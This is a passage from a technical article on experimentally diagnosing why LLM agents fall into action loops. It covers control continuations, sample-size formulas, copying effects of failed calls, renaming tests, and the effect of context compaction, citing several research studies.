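| Changed attribution | Keep the text of the earlier rounds but present it as another agent's work | Does it matter that the agent wrote the text itself? |
| Length-matched filler | Replace the earlier rounds with unrelated work of the same length | Is a long context enough, whatever it contains? |
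| Inserted error | Take a run that isn't looping and add an out-of-date test result | Can the suspected fault start a loop? |

The source to which an error is attributed can matter a great deal. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, moving identical wrong claims between the model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory raised the rate at which models openly corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points. An inserted error can also be a summary, as in experiments that pair continuations from a fuller record with continuations from a newly compacted one.

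An edited history may contradict the environment. If the agent deleted a file and the experimenter removes the deletion from the history, the history will imply that the file still exists, and the agent may behave oddly because of the contradiction. The experimenter can avoid this by restarting from before the deletion, or by running separate tests that change only the history, only the environment, and both.

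Any edit also changes the amount of text, and adding any text might disturb a loop. If one group of continuations gets a line about the earlier tests, another group should get a neutral control, which is an equally long line in the same place about something irrelevant, such as the date of the last backup.

Good neutral text is hard to find. *Feedback That Backfires* tested whether a failed call in the context makes the same call more likely. As a control, it replaced the failed call with a different failed call, which removed most of the effect but not all of it. The replacement was a variant of the original call and shared most of its wording, so it still encouraged some copying. An unrelated call would have been a cleaner control.

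### Repeat the agent's own action

Some loops end simply because someone restarts the agent. An experiment therefore also needs continuations in which nothing changes, and Canale and Soulis build these into their score. Their agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. When an agent fails a task, another model studies the run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The experimenters restore the state before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent finish by itself. They define the causal repair of replacing action *a*ₜ at step *t* with *a*′ as

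ρ̂(*t*, *a*′) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ)

where *Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The second term comes from continuations that repeat the agent's own action at the same step. There are five continuations for each term (*k* = 5).

In one refund task, seven of the thirteen diagnosing models corrected an email at step 43 and got five successes out of five. The control, repeating the agent's own email, succeeded once out of five, so their causal repair was 80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and none of its five continuations succeeded. Repeating the agent's own refund succeeded three times out of five, so this change scored −60 points. Without the control, the harm would have been missed, because zero successes could also mean that the change had no effect.

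The benchmark needed failures that would not resolve without intervention. Canale and Soulis replayed each candidate run five times from just before its first irreversible action, leaving the agent's action unchanged, and kept only the runs that recovered at most once. This left 62 runs, which recovered unaided 3.5% of the time on average. When they restarted the same runs from randomly chosen steps, again leaving the agent's action unchanged, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The chance of recovery evidently depends on where the restart happens, so the control rerun has to start from the same step as the rerun with the change.

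*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses no such control. It counts a step as a cause of a failure if at least one of three replacements leads to success. If an agent would recover by itself 27.7% of the time, three replacements that have no effect would still produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.723³, or about 62%. This is an illustration, not an estimate of the paper's error rate, because *CausalFlow* used different tasks and, on three of its four benchmarks, had a model predict the outcome instead of re-executing the steps.

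Even a well-controlled repair can work without addressing the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would work, though the mistake began at step 5. Telling the cache agent to leave the cache on and finish would probably end the loop under all four explanations, so its success wouldn't help identify the cause. A useful test changes something that should help under one explanation but not the others.

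### Decide how many continuations to run

The number depends on how large a difference the experimenter expects. If a fraction *p*₁ of continuations loop in one group and *p*₂ in the other, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

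Chen and colleagues measured a large difference. Their agent repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the record of that call was in the context, and in 48.8% when they had removed it. With rates of 3% and 49%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.279 / 0.212, or between ten and eleven continuations per group. An exact test, which is safer with such small counts, needs about fifteen. Smaller differences require far more continuations. For rates of 30% and 44%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.456 / 0.0196, or about 180 per group.

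With five continuations per group, the result for a single case is statistically significant only if the difference between the groups is almost total. Five successes in one group and one in the other just passes the usual 5% threshold, but four and one does not. Canale and Soulis can use five because they average over 62 failures, and their margins of error are still around ten percentage points.

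These numbers apply to one frozen state. An engineer investigating one incident should run many continuations from that state, but a claim about an agent in general needs many different states. Chen and colleagues took eight samples from each of 300 histories. Samples from the same history tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.2, the value Pakhomov and Nijkamp assume within a task when planning a study, eight of them provide about as much information as three independent samples.

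### When the model runs on someone else's servers

Many agents use models that only the provider can run, which may make exact replay impossible. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to one hosted model with the same seed, none of the four comparable calls returned a matching response. On a setup they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Temperature zero doesn't guarantee a match, because rounding can vary slightly with the other requests the server is processing. Shah adds that some frontier models may not accept a temperature setting.

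The experiment is still possible because the model doesn't have to regenerate its past. The experimenter can put the model's recorded replies back into the context as text, restore the files and services, and let only the continuations vary. The experimenter then compares the rates of looping, with a confidence interval on each. Shah also recommends reporting how often the model repeats its recorded action when nothing has changed. Providers update their models, so it is sensible to alternate between edited and unedited runs instead of running one group this week and the other the next.

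Hidden text, such as the encrypted item in Codex's compacted history, is harder to work around. An experimenter can add a line about the earlier cache tests next to the encrypted item, but can't tell whether the item already contains that information.

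## Testing whether the loop comes from text generation

The copying version of the cache agent is the easiest of the four to test, because the experimenter only has to reword the context. If the agent starts another round only because its context is full of earlier rounds, rewording the context without adding information should stop the loop.

### How repetition feeds itself

Language models got stuck in repetition well before anyone used them as agents. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an early language model, the start of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With a decoding method that searches for the most probable text, the model named a Mexican university and then kept repeating the name. The researchers also found that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated. This held for the vast majority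 of phrases they tried, long or short, and even for randomly sampled ones.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of each of its tokens. For example, it compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". The test used 3,000 sentences, a third of them random strings of words, and repeated each one 100 times in the context of a model with 750 million parameters. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, and further copies raised it more until it levelled off. The probability rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with. A model at temperature zero tends to write such sentences, which helps explain why it gets stuck so easily.

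Small increases in each token's probability compound over a whole command. The model writes a ten-token command about once in a thousand tries if each token has a probability of 0.5, and about once in three if each has a probability of 0.9.

Some attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, find an earlier passage that matches the latest text and copy what came next. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how removing these "induction heads" eliminated most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its context. An agent needs that ability, for instance to copy a file name correctly. But the same matching could keep the cache agent looping. Its latest steps, "off, test", match an earlier "off, test", which was followed by "on". Copying can therefore produce an undo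 cycle as well as exact repeats.

Induction heads probably don't explain all repetition. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that follows ordinary text with repetition encouraged by examples in the prompt. It found that several mechanisms can produce the same output, and that the heads that start a repetition contribute differently from those that sustain it. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) explains that researchers also disagree about whether the root cause is repetitive training text or the trained network. Diagnosing a single loop doesn't require settling that dispute, because on either account the text in the context can sustain the loop.

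### Why reasoning models loop

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them many chances to repeat themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive units of text appeared at least 20 times. A looser rule, which required a run of only ten units to appear at least ten times, flagged far more responses, but nearly all the extra ones they inspected contained only harmless repetition, such as repeated use of an algebraic expression.

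At temperature zero, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, the larger model whose outputs it had learned from, looped in 4%. Pipis and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to errors in learning, because a student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would not loop much more than the teacher does. The student looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems instead. They often found the answer and then repeatedly announced how they would present it.

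Their Proposition 3.1 shows how such an error can cause a loop. Suppose there are *n* equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. The teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − *p* and an easy step, such as starting over, with probability *p*. A student that can't tell the situations apart learns the average over all of them. The easy step is available everywhere and keeps its full share, but each correct step belongs to only one situation in *n*:

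P(easy step) = *p*,  P(each hard step) = (1 − *p*)/*n*

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the student assigns probability 0.30 to the easy step, which is starting over, and 0.70/5 = 0.14 to each hard step. At temperature zero, the teacher always moves forward and the student always starts over, even though the student's five hard steps have a combined probability of 0.70. By the temperature rule from the first section, the student starts over 90% of the time at temperature 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1.

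Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", by which they mean a learning error rather than a preference for safe options. They trained a small model on walks through a graph where five paths leave a junction and only one leads to the goal. At temperature zero, the model kept moving back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. When they shortened the paths, which made the correct step easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared. The training walks still returned to the start just as often at each step, so if the model had looped because it preferred starting over, it should have kept looping.

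A second kind of learning error appears even when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the graph task, the training walks chose among the five paths at random. The trained model gave some paths slightly too much probability and tended to favour the same ones each time it returned to the junction. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, which might be copying, since the text already contained that choice. Copying less easily explains why its second choice, which it never took, was also the same on 60% of visits. An agent can therefore keep returning to the same option partly because it misjudges the options in the same way each time.

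In one real transcript, the loop depended on the model and not on the preceding text alone. Pipis and colleagues cut off a response from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student model, just before its final loop, then had both the student and its teacher continue from that point. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that one of the student's 50 continuations contained an idea needed for the solution, compared with 34 of the teacher's 50.

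Repeated text still makes a loop harder to leave. When Pipis and colleagues mixed one endlessly looping example per thousand into the graph model's training data, the model's probability of starting over rose towards 1 as a loop went on. That probability stayed roughly constant when the training data had no such examples.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence in reasoning models. The model gets stuck on the problem, then makes the same points in different words, and only later repeats itself exactly. After that, its attention to the recent text keeps the loop going. On 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles, two leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, looped about 5% to 7% of the time, and the worst open model looped 62%.

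Duan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and how often it looped, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less. The disagreement may come from comparing models with different training. Both teams tested the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and within that family Duan and colleagues measured a looping rate of 62% at 7 billion parameters and 50% at 32 billion.

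### What a failed call does to the next one

An agent differs from a model writing freely because its environment can report that an action failed. Gumaan's *Feedback That Backfires*, from August 2026, measures whether that report makes the agent less likely to try the same call again. The measure is the corrective gain

*G* = ln π(*a* | *C*) − ln π(*a* | *C* ⊕ (*a*, *o*))

where *a* is the failed call, *o* is the error message, *C* is the context before the attempt, and π(*a* | *C*) is the probability that the model writes *a* in that context. A positive gain means that the record of the failure makes a repeat less likely, which is what the harness is meant to achieve. The unit is the nat, and a gain of −1 nat means that the call has become about 2.7 times as likely.

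To find out what drives the change, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, *o*₀, which reports neither success nor failure. The loss then splits into two parts:

−*G* = [ln π(*a* | *C* ⊕ (*a*, *o*₀)) − ln π(*a* | *C*)] + [ln π(*a* | *C* ⊕ (*a*, *o*)) − ln π(*a* | *C* ⊕ (*a*, *o*₀))]

The first bracket is the effect of the call appearing in the text (copying). The second is the effect of learning that the call failed (meaning).

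Gumaan tested six models in a simulated office with twelve tools and created wrong calls by altering correct ones, for example by misspelling an argument's name. The average gain was −17.38 nats, which, averaged over the length of the call, made each token about 2.8 times as likely. Copying accounted for 14.50 nats, or 83%, and the meaning of the error message accounted for most of the rest. The message made a repeat slightly more likely instead of less likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. When three of the models repaired Python programs, the error message slightly discouraged a repeat, but the effect of copying was about 61 times as large.

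Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. At temperature zero, the models never wrote the failed call before the attempt, but afterwards they wrote it word for word in 19% of cases on average. The rate was 43% in the smallest model and zero in two others.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 tasks with up to six steps each, again at temperature zero. Gumaan counted a run as ending in a loop if the model used all its steps and repeated an action.

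| What the harness does after a failed call | Runs ending in a loop | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the call with a description and bans the exact call | 4% | 7% | 33% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 8% | 16% | 33% |
| Keeps the call in the context but bans writing it again | 12% | 8% | 42% |
| Keeps the call and instructs the model not to repeat failures | 17% | 24% | 58% |
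| Keeps the call and error (the standard method) | 29% | 31% | 42% |
| Deletes the call and error (a clean restart) | 67% | 80% | 33% |

With only 24 tasks, 4% is one run and 67% is sixteen. Exact repeats clearly increased after a clean restart and clearly decreased under either version of the ban. The description alone seems to help, but its margin of error includes zero. The agent solved more tasks when instructed not to repeat failures, but the instruction had no clear effect on repetition, so the share of tasks solved is a poor measure of whether a change has reduced copying.

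### Whether larger models do the same

The largest model Gumaan tested had 1.7 billion parameters. Within each model family, recording a failure did less harm as size increased, mainly because larger models copied less. A line fitted to the data reaches zero harm at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan gives that number only to argue against using it. Leaving out one model at a time produces estimates from 20 to 79 billion, so the experiment doesn't show whether large models have the problem.

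*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested models on repeated choices among ten actions with uncertain rewards. A 2-billion-parameter model became more certain of whichever action appeared most often in its context, even if its rewards were low. A 27-billion-parameter model largely avoided this but settled too early on the best action it had tried. A larger agent may therefore repeat itself because it explores too little.

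*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that increasing model size didn't fix this. The experiment measured errors of any kind, so it doesn't contradict the finding that larger models are less likely to copy exact calls.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A wrong answer already in the conversation reduced performance by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding, and the models tended to repeat it. The models weren't told that the answer was wrong, whereas an agent usually gets an error message. *Contextual Drag* (2026) comes closer to an agent's situation because it separately examined cases where a model had correctly judged a draft to be wrong. On an arithmetic puzzle, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without the draft,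 while the Nemotron models partly recovered. A past mistake may therefore influence a model's next answer even after the model has recognised it.

Nam and colleagues also found an effect that is easy to mistake for a preference reversal. They asked models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims. When the context contained the opposite view, either as the user's opinion or as the model's own earlier answer, models could reverse their usual answer to match it. If the cache agent once wrote that fresh data matters more than speed, that sentence may influence its later choices for as long as it stays in the context. An experimenter should therefore remove such statements in one group of continuations before concluding that the agent's priorities changed on their own.

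### Vary the temperature

Looping fell as temperature rose in every reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested, so the obvious test is to run continuations at several temperatures. The result is less informative than it seems. Suppose one token decides whether the agent writes `true` or `false`. Let *c* be the part of the log-odds that disappears when the experimenter rewords the earlier rounds, and let *v* be the rest, which includes whatever the agent favours. At temperature *T*,

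ln [P(`true`) / P(`false`)] = (*c* + *v*) / *T*

Raising the temperature shrinks *c* and *v* in the same proportion. If *c* + *v* = 2, the agent writes `true` 98% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 88% of the time at temperature 1. These rates are the same whether copying contributes all of that sum or none of it.

Copying and preference reversal can lead to different behavior over many steps. One unusual token may break a copied pattern, after which the repetition no longer reinforces itself. An agent whose priority really alternates between speed and fresh data should resume switching after an interruption. If the cache loop ends at temperature 0.8 and does not return, that is some evidence for copying.

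A higher temperature can also create loops, because it makes an agent switch more often between options it rates almost equally. A loop that survives at a high temperature doesn't necessarily reflect a preference, since Duan and colleagues found that models repeated cycles of digits even at temperature 1. A drop in looping doesn't mean the fault is gone, either. In one version of the graph task, the model that Pipis and colleagues trained took an average of 67 steps at temperature 1, where a perfect learner would have taken 25.

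### Replace the past action with a description

A more direct test removes the exact wording of the agent's earlier steps but keeps the information. For the cache agent, the harness could replace the earlier edits and test runs with a summary of which settings the agent tried and what happened each time. If the agent loops because it copies earlier text, it should loop less, but if its priorities keep changing, it should keep switching because it still has the same facts.

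In Gumaan's experiment, replacing the failed call with a description removed 76% of the increase in the call's log-probability. The description included a note that the call was "not repeatable", so it might have worked as an instruction. To check this, Gumaan replaced the call in two of the models with a marker that indicated only that an attempt had failed. This removed slightly more of the increase than the full description did. Adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls, while leaving the call in the context, changed almost nothing. Both results suggest that the reduction came from removing the call's wording.

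A description can also change what the agent knows. If the agent had overlooked results in a long transcript, a clear comparison of both settings might remind it of them, and the loop would stop for that reason. To check, the experimenter can add the same description to a third group of continuations that keep the original text. If this group also stops looping, the description probably helped by informing the agent. If only the group without the original text stops, copying is the better explanation.

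If the loop continues, copying may still have contributed earlier, but the agent can also reach the same action without copying. In one of Gumaan's tasks, the model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. It wrote the same failing command five times in a row under the standard harness, and did so again when descriptions replaced the failed calls. The context still contained the task and the list of tools, which had led to the wrong command in the first place.

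### Rename the options

Renaming the settings can show whether an agent is repeating text or choosing an outcome. Suppose the two settings appear in the log as "profile A", which turns the cache on, and "profile B", which turns it off. At the frozen state, the agent has just tested B, and in earlier rounds it chose A next. The experimenter now swaps the names in the configuration and tells the agent that A now turns the cache off and B turns it on. The agent should still write A if it is copying the sequence, but should write B if its preference has just switched back to having the cache on.

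This test works only if the agent notices the swap. If it overlooks the announcement, it will write A even if it wants the cache on, and the experimenter will mistake a failure to use information for copying. The experimenter can detect this by asking the agent what each name now means, in separate continuations so that the answer doesn't affect the ones being measured. A model may also write A more often than B whatever they stand for, so half of the runs should start with the opposite assignment.

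A gentler version of the test is to give the options new names that appear nowhere in the log, such as "profile C" and "profile D". This prevents the agent from copying an option's name, but the agent can still continue a pattern such as "now try the other one". Duan and colleagues observed that models can repeat an idea before they repeat its wording. If the loop stops under the new names, that is evidence for copying, but if it continues, the test rules out only the copying of names.

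### Compare neutral and failure messages

In this test, the experimenter keeps the past action word for word and changes only the reply to it. One group of continuations follows a failure message, another follows a neutral acknowledgement of the same length, and a third follows a success message. An agent that chooses actions for their results should act differently depending on the reply. For example, if it is trying to save a file, a message that the path doesn't exist is a reason to try another path. If the agent is instead copying its earlier text, it should repeat the action at about the same rate in every group.

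Gumaan's small models fit the copying prediction on tool calls. A repeat was about as likely after a failure message as after a success message, or slightly more likely. Shortening the error message or adding a hint about the correct argument had no clear effect. But when the message quoted the failed call, so that the call appeared twice in the text, a repeat became 0.71 nats more likely, or about twice as likely. A second identical failure in the context added 3.33 nats.

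An unchanged repeat rate, whatever the reply, is still ambiguous, because an agent that never uses the reply would also produce it, and Chen and colleagues observed repeats of calls still visible in the context. Comparing a timeout with a success can also mislead, because a retry is sensible after a timeout but often pointless after a success. An agent with stable aims might therefore repeat a failed call more often than a successful one. The test works best with an error that a retry cannot fix, such as a misspelled tool name.

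For the cache agent, the messages are test results. If the experimenter changes the reported running times so that one setting is clearly faster, an agent choosing for speed should settle on that setting. An agent that is copying the sequence should keep switching, and an agent whose priorities alternate between speed and fresh data might too. This comparison can show that the agent isn't responding to speed, but it can't distinguish copying from a preference reversal unless the experimenter also rewords the earlier rounds.

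### Bans, clean restarts and false observations

Banning a particular string can have a strong effect on a loop but reveals little about its cause. Gumaan's harness stored the tokens of each failed call and blocked the last token whenever the model had written all the others. Blocking the first token would also have blocked many corrected calls, which often begin the same way. The ban cut exact repeats from 31% of failed calls to 8%, but in the kilometre task the model kept writing the same command with fragments of the error message added as an extra argument. In that task, no failed call was an exact repeat any more, but the model was no closer to completing it.

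A ban on writing `cache: true` would stop the cache agent from making its usual edit under all four explanations. If the agent then switched the cache on another way, the cause could be that it wants the cache on or that it is copying its earlier command with slight changes.

A clean restart removes bad examples from the context by deleting the failed attempt, then lets the agent try again. In Gumaan's experiment it had the worst result because it restored the exact context that had produced the failure. At temperature zero, the same context led to the same call. An observer might mistake this consistency for a firm preference, although the agent had received the same input each time. With a higher temperature, the agent could have escaped the loop by chance. For the cache agent, a clean restart would also erase the record of both trials, so an agent that had been repeating itself by copying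 its context might now try both settings again because it had no memory of trying them.

False information can reduce looping too. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had a model use a robot arm to solve a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which lock others in place. OpenAI's o1 solved it in 80% of trials, whether it saw ordinary camera images or received an exact description of every part. It reached that rate within 11 steps with the images but needed 15 with the description. Yet it misread the results of about 22% of its moves from the images and only 5% from the description.

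Zenkri and Brock then ran a simulated version with GPT-4o and reversed the reported outcome of its moves at random. When they reversed 40% of the reports, the success rate was 2.85 times the 23% achieved with accurate reports. Action loops, which they defined as any sequence of three or more moves that recurred in a trial, became about 26% less common, from about 80%. Reversing more than 40% of the reports made both results worse. They suggest that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the model sees the same state again and has nothing new to prompt a different move.

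This is consistent with repetitive text sustaining the loops, but the link between fewer loops and more success is a correlation, and both models are now old. The false reports also made the context less repetitive while giving the model wrong beliefs about the puzzle, and either change could have led it to try other moves. A follow-up could keep every report true and vary only the wording, so that "the bar did not move" sometimes becomes "the bar is still in its old position". If that reduced looping as much as the false reports did, repetitive text would be the more likely cause.

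## Testing whether the agent lost or ignored its own record

The forgetful cache agent keeps switching because its summary omits the fact that it has already tried both settings. An agent with a complete record in its context could behave the same way if it didn't use that record when choosing what to do. People call both faults forgetting, but a better summary helps only when the record is missing.

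When an agent has to look things up in a memory store, it more often lacks the record it needs than fails to use one it has. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,540 questions about long conversations, which it had to answer from a handful of retrieved notes. Depending on how the system stored and searched the notes, the model lacked the information it needed on 11% to 46% of the questions. On 4% to 8%, it had a relevant note and still answered wrongly. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) tested agents that had to use remembered facts in tool calls. Missing facts were again the most common fault, but failures to use available facts made up a larger share of the errors in stronger memory systems.

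### How much looping compaction adds

DeLoop, the October 2026 paper that supplied the exact-repeat rule, measured how compaction affects loops. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which adapts programming puzzles so that an agent solves them through tool calls. Once the history passed a set length, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model summarised everything in between. They also tried cutting off older text without a summary. They counted a run as looping if it contained at least one repeated call that returned the same result.

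| What the agent sees of its past | Runs that loop |
|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% |
| Summary once the history passes 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
| Summary once it passes 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Summary once it passes 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Older text cut off at 4,096 tokens, no summary | 65.3% |

Larger models also looped more under compaction. The rate rose from 26.0% to 38.5% for Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues also ran Google's commercial Gemini models on the same tasks with and without compaction. With it, the rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 46.5% to 65.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash, and from 40.8% to 47.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The paper also reports a 2.9-fold increase for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with the 1.9-fold increase here, but that figure compares all the full-history runs with only those compacted runs that were long enough to trigger a summary, and long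 runs loop more anyway.

The Gemini runs were short, so Chen and colleagues triggered compaction at 1,400 tokens. Agents in ordinary use have far more room, so these rates don't show how often those agents loop. Llama-3.1-8B, an exception to the pattern, looped in 44.0% of runs with its full history and 43.7% with summaries, so an agent can loop often without having lost any of its history.

The evidence that compaction causes loops is weaker for undo cycles than for exact repeats. Chen and colleagues also counted alternations, in which the agent calls a tool with one argument, then another, then the first again, within three calls. Exact repeats rose from 6.6% of Qwen3-8B's actions to 24.8% under compaction, while alternations stayed at 0.3% to 0.4%. The cache agent runs tests between its edits, so this count would miss its cycle. Compaction could still cause such cycles, but these data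 don't show that it does.

### Absent records and unused ones

The deletion experiment described earlier is the clearest evidence that an absent record causes repeats. Removing the record of Qwen3-8B's latest call raised the rate at which the model repeated that call from 3.3% to 48.8%. Chen and colleagues didn't select the 300 histories for loops, so the difference isn't confined to moments when the agent was already stuck.

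Keeping the record didn't prevent loops over a whole run. With summaries at 4,096 tokens, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context in 25.2% of runs. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had replaced with a summary. Since 25.2% is close to the 29.0% of runs that loop with the full history, compaction seems to add loops to those that already happen when the agent doesn't use its record. The agent probably also failed to use its record in some of the 32.1%, because the model was instructed to list its past actions in the summary and may have done so.

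An agent that usually respects its record can still loop in almost a third of its runs, because a small chance of repetition at each step adds up over a run. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of twelve steps, about the average length of a full-history run, it would loop in 1 − 0.967¹², or 33%, of runs. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they aren't.

Chen and colleagues also examined 150 moments when the agent did loop, and 80 when repeating a call was reasonable because the call had previously returned something new. They rebuilt the context in several ways and measured how often the agent made the same call.

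| Context | Repeats where the call was a loop | Repeats where a retry was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| History before the agent first made the call | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| History ending right after that call | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history up to the decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history without the record of the call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

The agent almost never repeated a call it had just made, but it repeated calls more often after other steps had followed. The record also affected loops much more than it affected reasonable retries. So the agent used its record sensibly, but less reliably as the history grew.

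The wording of the record had little effect on how often the agent repeated the looping call. In a similar test, the agent repeated it in 15.3% of samples with the original text, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with neither. If the agent were repeating the call because it copied the wording of earlier text, the original text should have led to more repeats than the one-line statement.

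Explicit lists of past actions didn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues tested three kinds. The agent looped in 52.0% of runs when its summary included a trace of every executed call, 54.0% when it included warnings about past actions, and 62.7% when it included a ledger of what the agent had tried, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary summary. Each figure for a list comes from a single set of 300 runs and has a margin of error of almost six points, so the lists may have helped or hurt a little, but they didn't bring the rate back to 29.0%.

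### Why the training repair doesn't point to a preference

Chen and colleagues reduced loops by training the model on its own mistakes. Each training example contains a context *x* in which the agent looped, the looping action *y*⁻, and the first later action *y*⁺ in the same run that was different and not itself a loop. In the grid task from the first section, *y*⁻ is the repeated search for a server and *y*⁺ is marking that server as visited. Training minimises

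−ln σ( β [ln (π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − ln (π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*))] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far training moves the model. The loss falls as *y*⁺ becomes more probable relative to *y*⁻. After 8,000 examples, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs instead of 57.3%, with about the same success rate. Training on random pairs of actions from the agent's runs, in a separate test, didn't reduce loops, so the gain depended on labelling the looping action.

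This method is called direct preference optimization, where "preference" refers to the trainer's label marking one response as better than another. Training makes the better-labelled response more likely regardless of why the model tended to produce the other one, so the method's success doesn't show that the agent had preferred to loop. Chen and colleagues also tried penalising each looping action without using pairs of responses, which cut the rate to 15.0%.

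With the record deleted, the trained model repeated the looping call in 15.0% of samples, compared with 43.3% before training. Training had made it less likely to repeat calls in general, which reduces loops without restoring any memory.

Part of the improvement came from stopping sooner. At 250 moments when the original agent had looped, training cut repeats from 15.6% to 6.0% and raised the share of immediate final answers from 3.6% to 24.0%. Training didn't make the agent more likely to take the action that had originally broken the loop. Runs also shortened from 15.0 steps to 4.7, which left less time to loop, but the trained agent looped less at every stage of a run. Stopping early didn't lower its accuracy on the 164 tasks it answered fastest, where both versions solved 30.1%.

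### Before and after a compaction

An engineer can test whether a particular compaction caused a loop by restarting the agent with the context from just before the compaction and again with the context from just after, keeping files and services in the same state. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, did this at 590 compactions in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through code, running 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each. On the first action, agents restarted with the compacted context averaged 0.108 more blocked calls, which the environment rejected with an error, than agents restarted with the earlier context. Exact repeats increased by only 0.031 on the first action but by more on the second.

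This order suggests that the agent first acts on incomplete information, gets an error, and then repeats earlier work to recover what it lost. AppWorld lets agents look up most information again, so some of this repetition is sensible. It becomes a loop if the agent recovers the same information after every compaction without making progress on the task.

In another experiment, they measured how much a summary weakens the influence of recent events. They sampled 24 next actions from each of several contexts and compared them with the actions the agent chose with its full history. On a scale where 0 means the same mix of actions, the difference was 0.149 when the recent events stayed in their original form, 0.233 when a summary replaced them, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, the summary kept about 40% of the original text's influence.

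Summaries also made it harder for the agent to tell that it had finished. At the point where a run had originally ended, the agent stopped in 66.6% of samples with its full history, but in 44.6% with a summary under the tightest limit. When the harness instead cut the oldest text and kept recent steps intact, the agent stopped in 77.2% of samples.

Min and colleagues suggest that the summary may omit information, distort the agent's progress, or keep information that the agent then fails to use. They write that their "experiments do not fully separate these causes". Distortion is easy to overlook. If the cache agent's summary states that the cache breaks a test, when the agent only suspected this, an engineer who looks only for missing records will not find the error.

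A follow-up, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, ran the continuations to the end of the task and switched off later compaction, so that each comparison measured one compaction alone. For each one they estimated

*H* = success rate before − success rate after
*B* = steps needed after − steps needed before

where "before" and "after" refer to continuations from the context on either side of the compaction. They used nine continuations on each side at 197 compactions. In 151 cases the agent needed more steps after the compaction, but in only 12 did it need more than five extra. Only 11 compactions lowered the success rate by more than 50 points. Even if compaction had no effect, chance would lengthen about half of the comparisons, so some of the 151 small increases are probably noise.

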